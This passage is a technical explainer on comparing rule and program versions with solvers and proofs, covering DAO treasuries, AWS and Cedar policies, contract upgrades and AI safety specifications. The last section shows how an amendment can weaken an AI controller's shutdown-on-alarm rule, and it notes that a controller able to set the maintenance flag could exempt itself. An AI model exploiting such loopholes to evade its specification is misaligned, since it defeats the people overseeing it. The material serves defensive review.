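Programming languages usually apply "and" before "or", so the system evaluates the new rule as `(risk < 70 and risk < 40) or signers >= 2`. Two signers are now enough at any level of risk.

| Risk | Signers | Requests | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | Any | 160 | Permits | Permits |
| 40–69 | 2 or 3 | 60 | Permits | Permits |
| 40–69 | 0 or 1 | 60 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 70–100 | 2 or 3 | 62 | Refuses | Permits |
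| 70–100 | 0 or 1 | 62 | Refuses | Refuses |

The old rule permits 220 requests and the new one 282. The old rule refused all 62 of the additional requests because of their risk, no matter how many people signed.

Suppose the member had instead proposed `risk < 40 or (risk < 70 and signers >= 2)`. A text diff would mark most of the line as changed, but this version permits the same 220 requests as the old rule.

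### Two questions for a solver

A program could simply try all 404 requests. That stops working once a request includes an address or an amount of money, because the number of cases becomes astronomical. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") works on the conditions themselves. Given a formula, it either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. To compare two rules, a reviewer asks it two questions:

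1. Does any request satisfy the new rule and not the old one?
2. Does any request satisfy the old rule and not the new one?

The brackets example is small enough to work through by hand. The new rule permits a request if risk is below 40 or there are at least two signers. (The "below 70" has become irrelevant, since any risk below 40 is also below 70.) The old rule refuses a request if risk is at least 70, or if risk is at least 40 and there are fewer than two signers. Combining each way to pass the new rule with each way to fail the old one gives four possibilities:

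| Passes the new rule because | Fails the old rule because | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| risk < 40 | risk ≥ 70 | No |
| risk < 40 | risk ≥ 40 and signers < 2 | No |
| signers ≥ 2 | risk ≥ 70 | Yes |
| signers ≥ 2 | risk ≥ 40 and signers < 2 | No |

For the first question, the solver returns a witness from the third line, such as a request with risk 85 and two signers. Anyone can check the witness by applying both rules to it. The answer to the second question is no, because every request that the old rule permits has either a risk below 40 or at least two signers, and the new rule permits both kinds. This reasoning stays the same length however large the range of risk values is.

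The rules are equivalent if they permit exactly the same things. The new rule is more permissive if it permits everything the old one does and more, as is the case here, and less permissive if the reverse is true. Otherwise, each rule permits something the other does not.

### From procedures to access policies

Researchers first developed semantic diffs for programs. Horwitz, in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, described a technique that classifies each changed part of a program as a change in behaviour or only in text. Jackson and Ladd (1994), in *Semantic Diff*, described a tool that compares two versions of a procedure by their inputs and outputs, without first matching up the pieces of code, so it reports no difference when a local variable is renamed. They tried the tool on changes to a large real-time system and found the approach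 practical, though they called the experiment preliminary.

Their tool approximated a procedure's behaviour by recording which inputs each output depends on. This can reveal, for instance, that a payment now depends on the caller's address. It would miss the change in the brackets example, because the decision depends on risk and signers both before and after the edit.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that compares access-control policies by the decisions they produce. The policies are written in a standard language called XACML. Margrave turns each one into a decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions (is the person a student? is the action "assign"?) that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". It then follows both diagrams at once and collects every combination of answers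 that leads to different decisions.

Fisler and colleagues illustrate this with a university's rules on grades. Faculty may assign and view grades, and students may receive their final ones. A careless amendment gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave finds eight changes that grant access, and four involve final grades, even though assistants are supposed to handle only internal grades. An administrator reading this list would see the mistake without writing any formal requirement beforehand. When the amendment is corrected, the listed changes involve only assistants and internal grades.

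A later amendment let relatives of faculty take courses and receive grades. Its text mentioned only relatives, but some entries in the semantic diff involved relatives who were also faculty. A professor married to another professor could now both assign and receive final grades.

Margrave took at most 355 milliseconds to load a policy on an ordinary computer of the time, and the comparison took negligible time. But it covered only part of XACML and left out complex conditions. To analyse the brackets example, someone would have to turn "risk below 40" and "risk below 70" into separate yes/no questions and specify that the first implies the second. An SMT solver doesn't need this step because it has the rules of arithmetic built in.

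### Comparing policies at Amazon's scale

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has made this kind of comparison routine. Its customers write policies that determine, for example, who may read a file or start a server. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates two policies into formulas and uses solvers to check whether one permits everything the other does.

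In one example, the first policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. An administrator who checked only students' and assistants' access to these two files would get the same results under both policies. Zelkova compares all possible requests, so it would find that the second policy lets the public read the class roster.

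Zelkova compares two policies and reports whether the first is more permissive, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or meets something it can't handle. In a sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. The hard cases mostly come from wildcards, such as `*` for "any characters". Two leading solvers failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, although none does. AWS therefore added its own solver, and it now runs all the solvers in parallel and takes the first answer.

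In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova up to tens of millions of times a day. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, puts the current figure at a billion. Torlak also explains that Zelkova is sound, so if it finds no new access, there is none. But it isn't complete, so it can raise a false alarm about access that no real request could get.

Customers can run a similar comparison themselves. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* describes a check that compares an updated policy with the existing one and returns PASS if the update grants no new access and FAIL if it does. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests automatically approving changes that pass and looking more closely at the rest. AWS also gives instructions for running the check whenever a developer proposes a change to a shared code repository. AWS charges for each check, according to its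 *Checks for validating policies*.

This check answers only the first of the two questions. A new policy that locked everyone out would pass, since it grants no new access. An organisation whose people need access to do their work also has to check whether the new policy removes any access the old one allowed.

Comparing one document with its previous version can also miss a change in what the whole system permits, because access can depend on several policies together. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a photo folder in one account and a role called Ace in another. The folder's policy trusts Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace. If that account's administrator adds a policy that lets Ace read the photos, Ace gains access, although nobody has edited the folder's policy.

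Barnett and colleagues built a tool that models how AWS combines policies. One team at Amazon uses it before changing organisation-wide policies, to check whether the change would allow access that should never be possible or block access that applications need. The tool handles about two million requests a week and answers 99% of them within 349 milliseconds.

They also tested the model's accuracy by running about 1,500 cases through the model, the real authorisation code, and a third program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model and the real code agreed every time. The documentation, which describes rules that many organisations rely on, didn't match the code in two unusual situations because it was wrong or incomplete, and AWS corrected it.

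### Cedar, a language designed for comparison

AWS's older policy language grew with its customers' needs, and Zelkova had to work with the language as it was. Cedar is a newer, open-source language, and its designers chose its features so that a solver could always compare two sets of policies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar* that translating and answering a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

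AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which accompanied the release of a free toolkit in June 2025, works through an edit to a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits this into three policies that look easier to read:

- Permit owners to view their photos.
- Permit anyone to view PNG and JPEG files.
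- Forbid anyone to view private photos.

In Cedar, "forbid" overrides "permit", so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The tool reports the new policy set as "Less Permissive". Moving the privacy condition into the second policy fixes this, and the tool then reports "Equivalent". A check that looked only for newly permitted access would have passed the faulty version.

Cedar's analysis is sound and complete, meaning that it misses no differences and every difference it reports corresponds to a possible request. Torlak proved this by computer for five kinds of analysis, including equivalence and whether one set of policies permits everything another does. On eight example applications, the tool solved the median question in less than 40 milliseconds and found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

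The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they cover only a reference version of the software. AWS runs a faster translation of that version in production and compares the two every day on random inputs. Similar testing of Cedar's main decision software had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. Cedar keeps gaining features, and each one may require new proofs. Extending the proofs for three recent features took between a few minutes and eight days.

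The Cedar project published a library with these analyses in November 2025, and by mid-2026 its command-line tool could test whether two sets of policies are equivalent, whether one implies the other, and whether they overlap. A DAO that wrote its spending rules in such a language could compare every amendment with the current rules in well under a second.

An "equivalent" result holds for any data the application might store, such as the list of people in each team. But that data can change without an amendment. If a rule lets administrators do anything, adding someone to the administrators' team gives that person every permission, and a comparison of the rules shows no difference.

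### Why no tool can compare every pair of programs

A DAO's rules are usually ordinary programs, which are much harder to compare. No method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same.

No method can always decide whether two programs are equivalent. For any program P and an input for it, we can write two other programs. Program A just prints 0. Program B runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then prints 0. A and B behave the same exactly when P finishes. A method that always decided equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

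Comparing two Ethereum contracts by trying every possible transaction is impractical, because a single 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. It is possible in principle because Ethereum charges for every step of a transaction and stops the transaction when the payment runs out, so nothing runs forever.

Cedar avoids the problem by leaving out general loops, so every policy becomes a formula of limited size. Teams were a subtler difficulty because a team can belong to another team, but never to itself, even indirectly. Stating this condition for every possible team would make the question undecidable, and solvers might time out or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues proved that it is enough to state the condition for the limited number of people, teams and resources that a policy refers to.

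Each added feature can put this at risk. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an extension for AI agents that lets rules refer to earlier events. Cedar's analysis tools do not work on rules that do so.

### Partial answers for ordinary programs

No tool can compare every pair of programs, but several can find differences or prove that particular pairs are equivalent. Differential symbolic execution, which Suzette Person and colleagues introduced in 2008, runs both versions with symbols in place of actual inputs. Whenever the program reaches a branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. This produces a list of conditions and results for each version, which a solver can compare as it would two policies. To save time, the tool treats code shared by both versions as a black box that always gives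 the same output for the same input.

Microsoft Research's SymDiff compares programs one pair of procedures at a time. Once it has proved two versions of a procedure equivalent, it reuses that result wherever other code calls them. Its usual check proves only that both versions give the same results when both finish, so an edit that made a procedure run forever could pass.

Such tools have to work out which parts of the two versions correspond. Technion's *Semantic Diff*, a page about a related method, gives the example of a variable renamed from `count` to `total`. That method tries likely pairings, then calculates a range of states that includes everything each program could do. This range can include states that never occur, so the tool may report a difference that isn't real.

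A tool called hevm can compare two compiled Ethereum contracts. It runs both symbolically and uses a solver to search for a call that makes them return different results or store different values. It works on the compiled code that the blockchain runs, so it could show that a contract rewritten to save fees still behaves like the original.

Loops are the main gap, because a symbolic tool usually follows a loop for a set number of rounds and then stops. Suppose a contract pays a list of recipients, and the tool checks up to five rounds. A new version that pays the first five correctly but sends the sixth payment to an attacker would pass the check. The report should therefore state the limit, and reviewers should take "no difference found within five rounds" to cover only lists of up to five recipients.

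Trail of Bits' Diffusc tests an upgrade by running the old and new versions side by side. It finds the functions that the upgrade could affect and generates a test contract that makes the same calls to both versions. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of random inputs, then tries sequences of calls, looking for one that gives different results. This can reveal problems that only appear after several steps, and every difference it finds comes with a concrete example. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the versions behave the same, because random testing covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

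The fuzzer's starting data also matters. Compound's faulty 2021 upgrade overpaid only users with a particular history, so a fuzzer that started with empty accounts could easily have missed the bug.

A hidden trigger shows how the methods complement each other. If a new program misbehaves only when an input equals one secret 256-bit number, a fuzzer that picks numbers at random will practically never find that number. A solver reads it from the condition and returns it as a witness. An attacker could hinder the solver by storing only the number's hash, which the solver can't reverse. A cautious tool would still report that the branch might be reachable, and a person could then ask why a payment function contains a secret trigger.

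### Making a large difference readable

Reviewers can't do much with a list of thousands of requests, even if it is exact. The 62 requests in the brackets example are much easier to judge as a condition with a witness:

| Direction | Condition | Requests | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly permitted | Risk 70 or above, at least two signers | 62 | Risk 85, two signers |
| Newly refused | None | 0 | None |

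For a longer set of rules, it helps to group the changes by who is acting, what they do and what they do it to. The Cedar toolkit does this, so its report on the photo application had two lines, one for viewing and one for commenting. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (2020) explains another Amazon method, which uses software to reduce a complex policy to a small set of statements about who has access. A reviewer could apply it to both versions and compare the two short lists.

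*Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how AWS uses such findings. Few customers can write formal security requirements, so the software works out what a policy allows, and the customer says which parts are intentional. Reviewers of an amendment could do the same for each group of changes.

Reviewers can also filter out the changes they expect and check the rest. Margrave lets users query a semantic diff as they would query a policy. At the university, an administrator could ask for every change except those that give teaching assistants access to internal grades. The query would return the four changes that involve final grades for the careless amendment, and nothing for the corrected one.

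The number of affected requests is a less reliable way to decide what to read first, mainly because one newly permitted request that replaces the treasury's owner matters more than a million that let people read a public page. Counting is also difficult for solvers. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) discusses the problem for Zelkova, which treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses.

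A summary can leave something out whether a person, a fixed procedure or a language model wrote it. If its author states it as a condition, a solver can check it by looking for a request whose outcome changes but which the condition doesn't cover. If someone summarised the brackets edit as "affects only high-risk requests with three signers", the solver would return the request with risk 85 and two signers. A summary that covers too much, such as "affects requests with risk 70 or above", would pass this test. It is less precise, but it wouldn't hide any changes from voters.

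## Prove that a change does only what it states

Reviewers have to judge each case that a semantic diff lists. The proposer can make this easier by declaring in advance which cases should change. A program can then try to prove that the new rule changes those cases as declared and treats every other case as before. Optimism's signers do something similar when they confirm that a simulation shows the listed changes and no others. A proof is more thorough because it covers every request the rule could receive, while a simulation covers only one run.

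### Raising a threshold from 40 to 45

The treasury in the earlier example pays a request if `risk < 40 or (risk < 70 and signers >= 2)`, which permits 220 of the 404 possible requests. Suppose a member proposes to raise the 40 to 45. The statement of intended change names a region, which is the set of requests whose outcome should change. Here the region, R, contains the requests with a risk of 40 to 44 and fewer than two signers. The statement then makes one demand about requests inside the region and another about all the rest:

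```
for every request x in R:      Old(x) = refuse  and  New(x) = permit
for every request x not in R:  New(x) = Old(x)
```

The region covers five risk values and two possible numbers of signers, so the amendment should add exactly 10 requests.

A solver proves each line by searching for an exception and finding none, but this example is short enough to prove by hand. The old rule permits a request if its risk is below 40, or if it has at least two signers and a risk below 70. The new rule raises the 40 to 45, so it still permits every request that the old rule permitted. Any request that only the new rule permits must have a risk of 40 to 44 and fewer than two signers, because the old rule already permitted requests at that risk with two or more. The 10 requests in the region are therefore the only ones that change.

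Code with other thresholds fails the proof:

| Thresholds in the new code | Requests added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 70 | 10 | Proved |
| 45 and 75 | 20 | Fails. Witness: risk 70, two signers (outside the region, but now permitted) |
| 44 and 70 | 8 | Fails. Witness: risk 44, no signers (inside the region, but still refused) |
| 40 and 70 | 0 | Fails. Witness: risk 40, no signers (inside the region, but still refused) |

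As the last line shows, the statement has to say what must change as well as what must not. Otherwise, code that did nothing would pass, because it would leave every request outside the region unchanged.

The proof compares decisions on single requests that start from the same state, so it doesn't cover effects that build up over a series of requests. Suppose the treasury also has a weekly budget. A newly permitted payment on Monday could use up the money for an unrelated request on Friday. Friday's request would then go unpaid, even though the rule would treat it as it always had, given the same remaining budget.

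### Change contracts for software

The idea comes from software maintenance. Yi, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *Software Change Contracts*, developed a language for stating how a new version of a Java program should differ from the old one. An ordinary program contract describes what a procedure should do. A change contract describes only the difference, and the procedure must otherwise behave as before. In simplified form, a change contract for the threshold amendment would be:

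```
input:       risk is 40 to 44
old result:  refuse
new result:  permit
```

Any request that doesn't meet the first two conditions must get the same result from both versions.

A change contract can also define the new result in terms of the old one, which is often simpler than describing either version in full. In one example, a loop used to add the numbers from 1 to *k* − 1 and now adds those from 1 to *k*. Describing both versions takes two formulas, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 and *k*(*k* + 1)/2. The change contract needs only one, in which the new result equals the old result plus *k*.

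Yi and colleagues tested the language on 16 final-year students at the National University of Singapore, none of whom had used a contract language before. After one tutorial, the students scored 92% on 13 questions. They did best at modifying a program to fit a contract (100%) and worst at explaining a contract in English (86%), which is probably the task closest to what a voter does. The study didn't compare change contracts with ordinary ones, and none of the questions involved looking for a misleading contract.

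The researchers also built two checkers. One generates tests and runs them on both versions of a program. On ten changes to Ant, a tool for building Java software, it caught all four that the researchers already knew were faulty. But it keeps only tests for which the contract specifies a change in behaviour, so this result is little evidence that it would catch an unintended change elsewhere.

The other checker analyses source code with a solver and covers both demands. Yi and colleagues ran it 18 times on versions of Joda-Time, a date and time library. It verified 14 changes and rejected four, taking 7.4 seconds on average. One rejection was a false alarm, caused by a condition the solver couldn't handle. Two were correct but easy, since the researchers had deliberately left some tests out of date. The fourth exposed a real error, in which a repair to daylight saving time handling altered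 a result that should have stayed the same. The change contract for that repair was two lines long, while the code change deleted 95 lines and added 222. The checker also needed ten lines of ordinary contracts to avoid false alarms.

This checker can miss errors such as numbers that grow too large for the computer to store. It also examines one procedure at a time. When a procedure calls another, the checker assumes that the second one follows its change contract or, if it has none, that it hasn't changed. Reviewers therefore have to run the check on every procedure, because an attacker could otherwise hide a change in one that has no contract.

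### A fixed specification and a trusted deployer

In *Specification is Law*, Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed letting developers upgrade an Ethereum contract only with a proof that the new code meets a formal specification. The developer writes the specification first, listing the contract's functions and the conditions that must hold whenever each one succeeds. In a simple wallet, for example, a withdrawal must reduce the caller's balance by the amount withdrawn and leave all other balances unchanged. The specification stays fixed for the contract's lifetime, and only the code can change.

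A service called the trusted deployer handles each upgrade:

1. The developer submits the new code.
2. The deployer checks that its functions and stored variables match those in the specification.
3. It adds the specification's conditions to the code and runs solc-verify, a program that tries to prove that the code meets them.
4. If the proof succeeds, it deploys the code and points the contract's proxy to it. The proxy accepts upgrades only through the deployer.

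The deployer runs outside the blockchain because a proof would take more computation than Ethereum allows in a block.

Antonino and colleagues tried the verification on 50 versions of token contracts from public repositories. Each check took less than ten seconds. The verification found that 37 met the specification and 12 did not, and it was inconclusive for one. Some of the errors were serious. In one contract, the function for transferring several kinds of token at once takes a list of tokens and a list of amounts, which should be the same length, but the code required their lengths to differ.

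Another of the 12 looks deliberate. In a Uniswap token contract, spending on someone's behalf reduces the allowance they granted, unless it is the largest number the contract can store. People commonly use that number to grant an unlimited allowance. The specification had no such exception, so the deployer would have refused the contract.

An upgrade can also meet a fixed specification and still make changes that its description doesn't mention. Suppose the treasury's specification requires only that it never pay a request with a risk of 70 or more. A new rule that permitted everything below 70, with or without signers, would meet it, even though the rule permits 60 more requests than the old one. And because the conditions apply only to calls that succeed, an upgrade that made every withdrawal fail could meet the wallet's specification while locking up everyone's money. A statement of intended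 change would rule out both upgrades, because it requires everything its author didn't list to stay as it was in the old version.

### Refinement allows changes in one direction

An organisation may need to change the specification as well as the code. *Safe evolution of smart contracts*, by Sampaio, Antonino and colleagues, extended the framework to allow this, provided the new specification *refines* the old one, so that anyone who relied on the old specification can still rely on it. A refinement can guarantee more about a function's results (a stronger postcondition) or demand less of its callers (a weaker precondition). It can also add functions, or store data in a new form if the developer supplies a mapping from one form to the other.

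Whether this allows a looser spending rule depends on how the author wrote the old specification. If the specification is "pay only requests that qualify", paying 10 more requests violates it, and the deployer would reject the amendment even if every member wanted it. If the specification is "pay every request that qualifies", it doesn't restrict paying other requests, so paying more of them counts as a refinement. But so would raising the 70 to 75 or removing the limit altogether.

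| Check | Lower 40 to 35 | Raise 40 to 45 | Raise 40 to 45 and 70 to 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, rule written as a limit | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Refinement, rule written as a promise | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Refinement, rule written as both | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Statement of intended change ("raise 40 to 45") | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Only the last check separates the amendment that members approved from the one with an extra change.

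Refinement works well for a token standard, because other people's software depends on the old behaviour. It is a poor fit for a spending limit, which members may have good reasons to loosen. If the specification didn't allow that, they would have to move their money to a new contract. It would be better to require the new specification to refine the old one except where members voted to change it.

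### Fixed limits for every amendment

A DAO can also set limits that apply to all amendments. Cardano is a blockchain whose members vote on its technical settings and treasury. Its constitution allows the community to program some of the constitution's written limits, called guardrails, into the blockchain. Intersect, a Cardano membership organisation, wrote *Technical Rationale for Guardrails* for an interim constitution. It explains that a script blocks proposals that break these guardrails, at submission and before anyone votes.

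The script checks only treasury withdrawals and changes to settings. It doesn't check upgrades to the blockchain's core software, so a faulty script can't block the upgrade that would repair it.

For the example treasury, a script might require the lower threshold to stay between 30 and 50 and the upper one between 60 and 80. This check takes a few comparisons and needs neither a solver nor a statement from the proposer. It would block an amendment that raised the upper threshold from 70 to 90, but not the version that secretly raises it to 75, because 75 is within the limits.

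Fixed limits prevent one problem that proofs about single amendments do not. Members could raise the 40 by five points twelve times, each time with an accurate statement and a valid proof, and end up with a rule that permits 400 of the 404 requests. An upper limit of 50 would stop the third amendment.

Each guardrail also exists as both a text and a program, which can be inconsistent. Cardano's constitution includes a clause on what happens when they are.

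### When the statement is too broad

A proposer can get a valid proof of a nearly worthless statement. For example, the proposer of the version with thresholds 45 and 75 could declare only that decisions may change for requests with a risk below 80. The proof would succeed because nothing changes at 80 or above.

The change-contract language makes it easy to write a contract that allows too much, even by accident. If an author leaves out the condition on the new result, the checker accepts any result. If the author also leaves out the conditions on the input and the old result, the contract covers every case. An empty change contract therefore allows any change, whereas a procedure with no change contract isn't supposed to change at all.

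A DAO can require the statement to give a definite outcome for every case in the region, and require the region to contain only cases whose outcome changes. A solver can check the second requirement by looking for a request in the region that both rules treat alike. For "risk below 80", it might return a request with risk 10 and no signers, which both rules permit. The author would have to keep narrowing the region until it matched the semantic diff, so the statement would openly include "risk 70 to 74, two or more signers".

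Reviewers still have to compare the description with the statement as well as with the payload, because an attacker could declare both changes precisely in formal notation and tell voters about only one. Comparing the description with the statement should be much easier than comparing it with the code, because the statement is short and contains only changes. In the Joda-Time repair, a reviewer would have had two lines to compare with the description instead of 317 changed lines of code.

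### From the rule to the deployed program

The threshold proof is about two formulas, but the treasury runs a compiled program. The compiler could introduce an error, or the program could contain an extra function that neither formula mentions. Antonino and colleagues verify the source code, which would reveal some extra functions but not a compiler error.

*Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) presents EquiVM, a system that uses an AI agent to prove that a compiled program behaves as a more readable specification describes. No method can compare every pair of programs, so the agent looks for a proof specific to the program it is given. It writes the proof in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a wrong proof fails the check. Nobody has to trust the compiler either,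 because the proof is about the compiled program.

To review an amendment this way, a reviewer would prove that the old program matches an old specification and that the new program matches a new one. The reviewer would then check the difference between the two specifications against the stated intent of the change.

Agents have proved 35 real contracts with EquiVM, without any changes to the source code or the compiled programs. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou measured the cost in detail for nine of the hardest, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each took between six and 35 hours, and four needed only the initial prompt. Four of the nine were:

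| Contract | Agent's working time | Human prompts | Lines of proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (shared wallet) | 18 hours | 2 | 58,986 | 11 minutes |
| Morpho Blue (lending) | 14 hours | 1 | 84,090 | 16 minutes |
| Compound III (lending) | 26 hours | 6 | 155,651 | 33 minutes |
| Uniswap v3 (exchange pool) | 30 hours | 1 | 162,053 | 46 minutes |

Proving an amendment should usually take less work than proving the original program, because most of the code stays the same. After one change to a contract's source code, an agent repaired the existing proof in under two hours from a single prompt, compared with 18 hours for the original proof. Many DAOs vote for several days, which is enough time for a repair and often for a new proof.

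As proofs become easier to produce, more of the human work goes into the specifications. For the registry of the Ethereum Attestation Service, which records signed claims, the agent needed 16 human prompts to write the specification and two to prove it. The specifications for the nine contracts are also long, totaling 9,131 lines compared with 8,229 lines of source code. They describe precisely what each program does, but few voters would read them, so a DAO would still need a short statement of what an amendment changes.

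EquiVM's proofs also leave gaps that matter when someone may be trying to deceive the reviewers:

- **Running out of gas.** Gas is the fee that pays for each step of a transaction. A function that always runs out of gas counts as matching any specification, so an upgrade that locked everyone out could pass.
- **Log entries.** The proofs ignore what a contract writes to the blockchain's log. Reviewers are supposed to take a proposal's details from that log, so a new voting contract could pass the proof and still log false details.
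- **Extra assumptions.** Four of the nine proofs hold only under additional conditions. Reviewers have to check that these conditions are true of the deployed contract.
- **A different program.** Only five of the nine proved programs match one that is running on Ethereum, apart from details such as values set at deployment. The other four proofs are just as valid, but they are about programs that nobody seems to have deployed in that form. Reviewers should compare the proved program with the one whose code hash they recorded.

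Members also have to trust the checker, which in EquiVM consists of Lean's core, three standard axioms of logic and a formal model of Ethereum. The model passes Ethereum's official tests for the version it covers. For some large calculations, the proofs also rely on Lean's compiler, a much larger program in which an error would be harder to rule out.

A published proof at least lets members check the result themselves. The proposer can pay for the hours of AI work, and anyone can rerun the check in less than an hour. With a trusted deployer, members have to believe that one service ran the verifier honestly, and an intruder who took over its account could install any code. Antonino and colleagues planned to reduce this risk by running the deployer on protected hardware. They also discuss an earlier proposal in which the blockchain itself would check a proof before accepting new code. Members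 would then not need to trust a deployer, but the blockchain would first have to change its rules.

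## Review amendments to formal AI safety specifications

A verifier proves that an AI system meets its specification. If an amendment weakens the specification, the system only has to meet the weaker version, and the proof still succeeds. A successful proof after an amendment is therefore little evidence that the amendment was safe.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines one rule as weaker than another if it admits more runs, where a run is a record of how a system's signals change over time. If the new specification is weaker in this sense, every system that met the old one also meets the new one, so checking such a system a second time can't produce a failure.

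The amendment may also have no visible effect at first, because the existing system keeps behaving as before. The harm comes later, when engineers install a replacement that meets only the new specification and the verifier certifies it. Reviewers have to compare the old and new specifications directly to catch the problem at the time of the amendment.

### An exception for maintenance

Suppose an AI controller runs a machine in a factory. Its specification includes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. A proposer offers to "clarify how alarms work during maintenance":

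```
Old:  always (alarm -> shutdown within 5 steps)
New:  always (alarm and not maintenance -> shutdown within 5 steps)
```

The old rule requires a shutdown within five steps after every alarm. The new one exempts any alarm that sounds while the maintenance flag is set.

A model checker is a program that searches the possible runs of a modelled system for one that breaks a rule. To compare two rules, a reviewer can give it a model in which every signal may take any value at any step, and ask whether each run that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. Here it would find a counterexample such as this:

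| Step | Maintenance flag | Alarm | Shutdown | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set | No | No | Nothing due | Nothing due |
| 2 | Set | Yes | No | Shutdown due by step 7 | Nothing due |
| 3–6 | Set | No | No | Shutdown due by step 7 | Nothing due |
| 7 | Set | No | No | Broken | Nothing due |
| 8 onwards | Set forever | Any | No | Broken | Nothing due |

Nobody ever clears the flag, so the controller can ignore every alarm from then on. The new rule requires a shutdown only in cases where the old one did too, so the amendment only weakens the rule, even though it makes the rule longer and looks like an added detail.

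The first witness a tool returns may look much more harmless than this one. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a search over finite runs that finds a shortest run on which two rules disagree, or shows that the rules are equivalent. For the alarm rules, a shortest witness would be one step long, with the alarm sounding while the flag is set and the run ending before any shutdown. A voter could easily dismiss that as a technicality. The reviewer should add conditions to the query, such as "the flag is never cleared" or "alarms keep sounding", to find out how bad the newly permitted behaviour can get.

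The witness also raises the question of who sets the flag. If the controller can set it, the controller can exempt itself from the rule.

The proposer might respond by limiting each maintenance period to 60 steps. That rules out the run in the table, but a second query would find a run in which staff clear the flag for one step after each period and then set it again, and every alarm occurs while the flag is set. Members may accept this, or they may also want to limit total maintenance time.

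**Comparing rules within a model.** Reviewers can also restrict the search to runs that are possible in a model of the machine and its surroundings. This removes impossible witnesses, but the result then depends on the model. If, in the model, staff always clear the flag within an hour, the search will never return a run in which they don't. It is safer to compare the rules over all runs first, then use the model to sort the witnesses.

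The search can also stop too soon, as symbolic tools do with loops. Roy and Huang's software reports a failure if it has to examine more than 100,000 states. When it follows a model of the surroundings, it stops after 30 actions without deciding the comparison, so it would miss an amendment that let the controller ignore alarms 60 steps into maintenance.

Roy and Huang developed their search to help people who can't write temporal logic. It shows them runs instead of formulas. In one example, the user wants a robot to deliver each object before it picks up another. To distinguish that rule from a looser one that only requires some later delivery, the software shows the user a run that only the looser rule allows: pick up, pick up, deliver. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the looser rule. In tests on 36 rules, the software identified every one when it compared all the candidates.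 After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions for runs in general and 2.5 for runs within a model.

These tests used simulated users who always judged runs correctly, which real voters won't. But with an amendment, voters have only two rules to tell apart. To find out whether they approve, it is probably better to ask whether a machine may ignore alarms indefinitely if someone forgets to clear a flag than to ask whether they support a clarification.

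### Rules that hold because their condition never arises

A system with a disconnected alarm vacuously satisfies the rule "every alarm is followed by a shutdown", because the alarm never goes off. Under the new rule, a machine whose maintenance flag is always set would pass in the same way.

A vacuity check looks for this by making the rule impossible to satisfy whenever its condition arises. For the new alarm rule, the reviewer replaces "shutdown within 5 steps" with "false":

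```
always (alarm and not maintenance -> false)
```

This version forbids any alarm outside maintenance. If the modelled system satisfies it, no such alarm sounds in the model, and the original proof was vacuous. Otherwise, the model checker returns a run in which an alarm sounds outside maintenance, and the reviewer can confirm that a shutdown follows in that run.

It makes sense to run the check on both versions. If the system satisfied the old rule non-vacuously but satisfies the new one only vacuously, the amendment has in effect disabled the rule. If the result is vacuous under both versions, the model more likely contains a mistake, such as an alarm that isn't connected to a sensor.

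Vacuity checking can't replace comparing the old and new rules. If the flag is clear for even one alarm in the model, the new rule passes the check, no matter how many other alarms the rule exempts.

### When the specification sets a probability limit

Many specifications for AI systems will have to tolerate some failures. Ammann expects them to include probabilistic claims in temporal logic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome.

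Suppose the old rule is that at most 1 in 1,000 alarms may go unanswered, and the new one stops counting alarms during maintenance. Take a controller that ignores all alarms during maintenance and misses 1 in 2,000 of the rest. If 2% of alarms sound during maintenance, then out of 100,000 alarms:

| | During maintenance | Outside maintenance | Counted as failures | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2,000 unanswered | 49 unanswered | 2,049 | 100 |
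| New rule | 2,000 unanswered | 49 unanswered | 49 | 100 |

The controller exceeds the old limit about twentyfold and meets the new one comfortably.

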